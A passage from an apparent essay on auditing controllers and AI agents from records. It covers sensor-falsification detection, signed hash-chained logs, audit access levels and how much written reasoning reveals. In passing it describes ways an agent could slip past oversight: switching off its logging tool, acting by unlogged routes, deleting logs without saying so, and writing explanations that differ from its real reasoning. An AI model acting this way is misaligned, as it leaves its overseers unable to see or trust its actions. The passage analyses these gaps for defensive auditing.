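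$$y(x_1, a, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t$$

A run from $x_2$ with correct readings would have left the same record. We therefore can't tell the two runs apart from the record, as when a verdict is "unknown", but here the cause is a false reading rather than a missing one.

More data alone can't solve this. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) counts the equations and unknowns for a linear system with $n$ state components and $p$ sensors. After $\tau$ steps there are $p\tau$ equations, one per reading, but $n + p\tau$ unknowns, because every reading may contain its own falsification. An extra sensor or a longer record adds as many unknowns as equations. The checker therefore has to assume a limit on how many sensors give false readings.

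Suppose that at most $s$ sensors are false, that they are the same ones throughout, and that the others are exact. Two theorems then show how much redundancy is necessary and sufficient:

- The checker can detect every falsification that would mislead it about the state if and only if the readings still determine the state after the removal of any $s$ sensors. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove that this condition is equivalent to several earlier definitions of security.
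- The checker can recover the true state if and only if the readings still determine it after the removal of any $2s$ sensors, as Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove.

The number doubles because the checker has to distinguish between two explanations of the same record. In one, the state is $x$ and a group of $s$ sensors is false, while in the other, the state is $x'$ and a different group of $s$ sensors is false. Only the sensors outside both groups can tell these explanations apart, and there may be as few as $p - 2s$ of them. Recovery is therefore impossible if half or more of the sensors may be false.

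For the carriage, two position sensors are enough to detect that one is false, and three are enough to recover the true position. In general, if $s$ position sensors are false, detection requires $s+1$ position sensors in total and recovery requires $2s+1$. Speed sensors don't count towards these numbers because they can't determine the position. If two position sensors read 1.60 m and 2.10 m, the verdict on the fence is "unknown" however many speed sensors there are.

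*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that a safety monitor only has to recover the quantity that the rule is about, which may be less than the full state. For a speed limit on a carriage, exact readings from one position sensor and two speed sensors are enough even if one of the three is false, because each determines the speed by itself. The same sensors couldn't guarantee that the monitor recovers the carriage's position.

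Al-Eryani also shows the value of tamper-proof sensors. If these alone determine the safety-relevant quantity, safety can be checked even if all the other sensors give false readings. One reliable position sensor in a locked housing could therefore be more useful than several exposed ones, as long as the operator has good reason to trust it.

Real sensors also have ordinary errors, which can hide small falsifications. Lee and colleagues prove that a falsification that passes their test can't exceed a limit proportional to the ordinary error. Suppose the carriage has two position sensors, each accurate to within 2 cm unless falsified. Their correct readings can differ by up to 4 cm, so a falsified reading can go undetected only if it is within 6 cm of the true position. An auditor can allow for this by adding a few centimetres to the safety margin.

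The limit on the number of false sensors remains an assumption. Three sensors of the same model may have the same software fault and report the same wrong position, and the record would look correct. Sensors that work in different ways, such as a laser and a row of switches along the rail, are less likely to fail together.

A supplier may be able to allow this kind of check and still keep the readings secret. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) describes a program that estimates the plant's state from encrypted readings and actions. The program relies on the same condition that the state remain observable after any $k$ sensors are removed, where $k$ is the largest number of sensors that may give false readings.

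### Who writes and signs the log

Accurate readings are of little use if someone changes them afterwards. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes a tool that checks and logs the actions of software agents, describe a common protection. Each entry in their log includes a digest, which is a short code computed from the entry's contents, and the previous entry's digest. The software also signs each entry with a secret key held by the operator. If someone without the key changes an old entry or removes one from the middle, a check of the digests and signatures will fail.

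A signed hash chain protects the log less well against tampering by the operator than by other people, because the operator has the key and could rewrite the log and sign it again. The operator could also cut off the last entries and still have a valid chain. An auditor can guard against both by having a third party store the latest digest at regular intervals, because a later log that doesn't contain the stored digests can't be the original.

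Protecting the entries doesn't ensure that the log is complete. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent able to run commands on the same machine could switch off their tool or act by a route the tool doesn't cover. The log would then omit those actions but still pass every check, which is the problem of unrecorded channels again. Gaps are easier to notice in the carriage's log, where a line should arrive every 0.01 s, than in an agent's log, where an hour without entries may mean only that the agent had nothing to do. The recorder should therefore run where the agent can't reach it.

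A signature also doesn't make a reading true, because even in certified control a faulty sensor can sign a false one. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) criticises relying on authentication and encryption alone because these methods don't test whether readings are compatible with the physical process. A checker that has a model of the plant can run this test. If a signed log shows the carriage moving from 0.50 m to 1.50 m in a hundredth of a second, at least one of the readings must be wrong.

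Anyone who asks for the log should find out who could write to it, who holds the key and which actions it would never include. If the controller writes the whole log, the record is only the controller's account of its own behaviour. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that reads only messages from the agents it supervises can't guarantee safety if an adversary controls even one message channel, however well the monitor detects accidental faults.

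### Can an outside audit reveal intentions?

People who audit AI systems disagree about how much they can learn from outside. A black-box auditor can choose inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box auditor can also study the model's weights and internal activity and retrain it. Casper and colleagues also define "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who receives only a finished record has less than black-box access, because someone else chose the inputs.

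Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. And a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased.

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether the model's internal activity distinguishes between a user who claims to be conservative and one who claims to be liberal. If it doesn't, this is stronger evidence that the model won't pander in that way. But failing to find the distinction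 may only mean that the search method was too weak. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to apply the most thorough ones to large models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides evidence about the actual system under audit and works whatever is inside the system. The paper also discusses when auditors need stronger access, so its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

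Osogami goes further and proposes regulating agents by their actions. The developer of an agent that works on the open internet can list its possible actions and record each one, but nobody can observe or even define the state of the world in which it acts, which many safety methods use to judge an action. The developer would have to submit the list, a limit on how many actions the agent may take before a human steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences of actions are safe. If experience shows that all sequences of $T-1$ actions have very low risk, the regulator may allow $T$.

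A record can show whether the agent stayed within its limit, even if we don't know what the agent wanted. But showing that the limit is safe has the same problem of coverage. With 50 possible actions, there are about $10^{17}$ sequences of length ten, and no amount of experience will include more than a tiny share of them. One more action can also make a large difference. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the list. Osogami describes the proposal as a baseline that doesn't fully solve the problem, and offers no solution for several agents that happen to work together without communicating.

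I think the two sides are mostly arguing about different claims. Casper and colleagues are right about claims such as "this controller would not cross the fence if it had the chance" or "this model has no hidden bias", which are about what a controller would do in situations that didn't occur, or why it did what it did. A clean record is weak evidence for either kind of claim, and access to the controller's internals may help.

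That argument doesn't affect claims such as "the motor can supply at most 5 J". An energy tank limits a hostile controller as much as a clumsy one, so checking the limit doesn't require knowing the controller's intentions. This holds as long as the controller can't change the tank and the energy measurements are right.

Such limits are much harder to set for a software agent that deals with people. In one of Osogami's examples, a legal team believed that fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT were real and submitted them to a court. The system only produced text, and the harm came from what people did with it. No unit like the joule measures a document's effect on its reader, so limiting the number of documents doesn't limit the harm.

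### Written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they act. If the developer records this text, an auditor can read it without access to the weights, so it is observable data like any other output. The auditor can confirm from the log that the model wrote "I should ask for permission first", but this does not establish whether the sentence influenced what the model did next.

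Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. That evidence concerns explanations given on request. Reasoning written before an action might be more informative, because the model can use it as it works, but it still comes from the system under audit. An auditor can check a position reading against a second sensor or the laws of motion, but has no independent measurement of a plan to check the written reasoning against.

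Instructions written by people are also an unreliable guide to what an agent will do. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that one agent ran while following the documentation of 39 add-on "skills". Only two appeared word for word in the documentation, and 50 had a type of consequence that none of the documented code had. An auditor could find those consequences from a log of the commands, but not from the instructions alone.

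Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting danger than for ruling it out. If an agent writes that it intends to delete the production logs, the operator has good reason to stop it. But an agent may also delete them without writing about it first, so a safety check should still examine every command.
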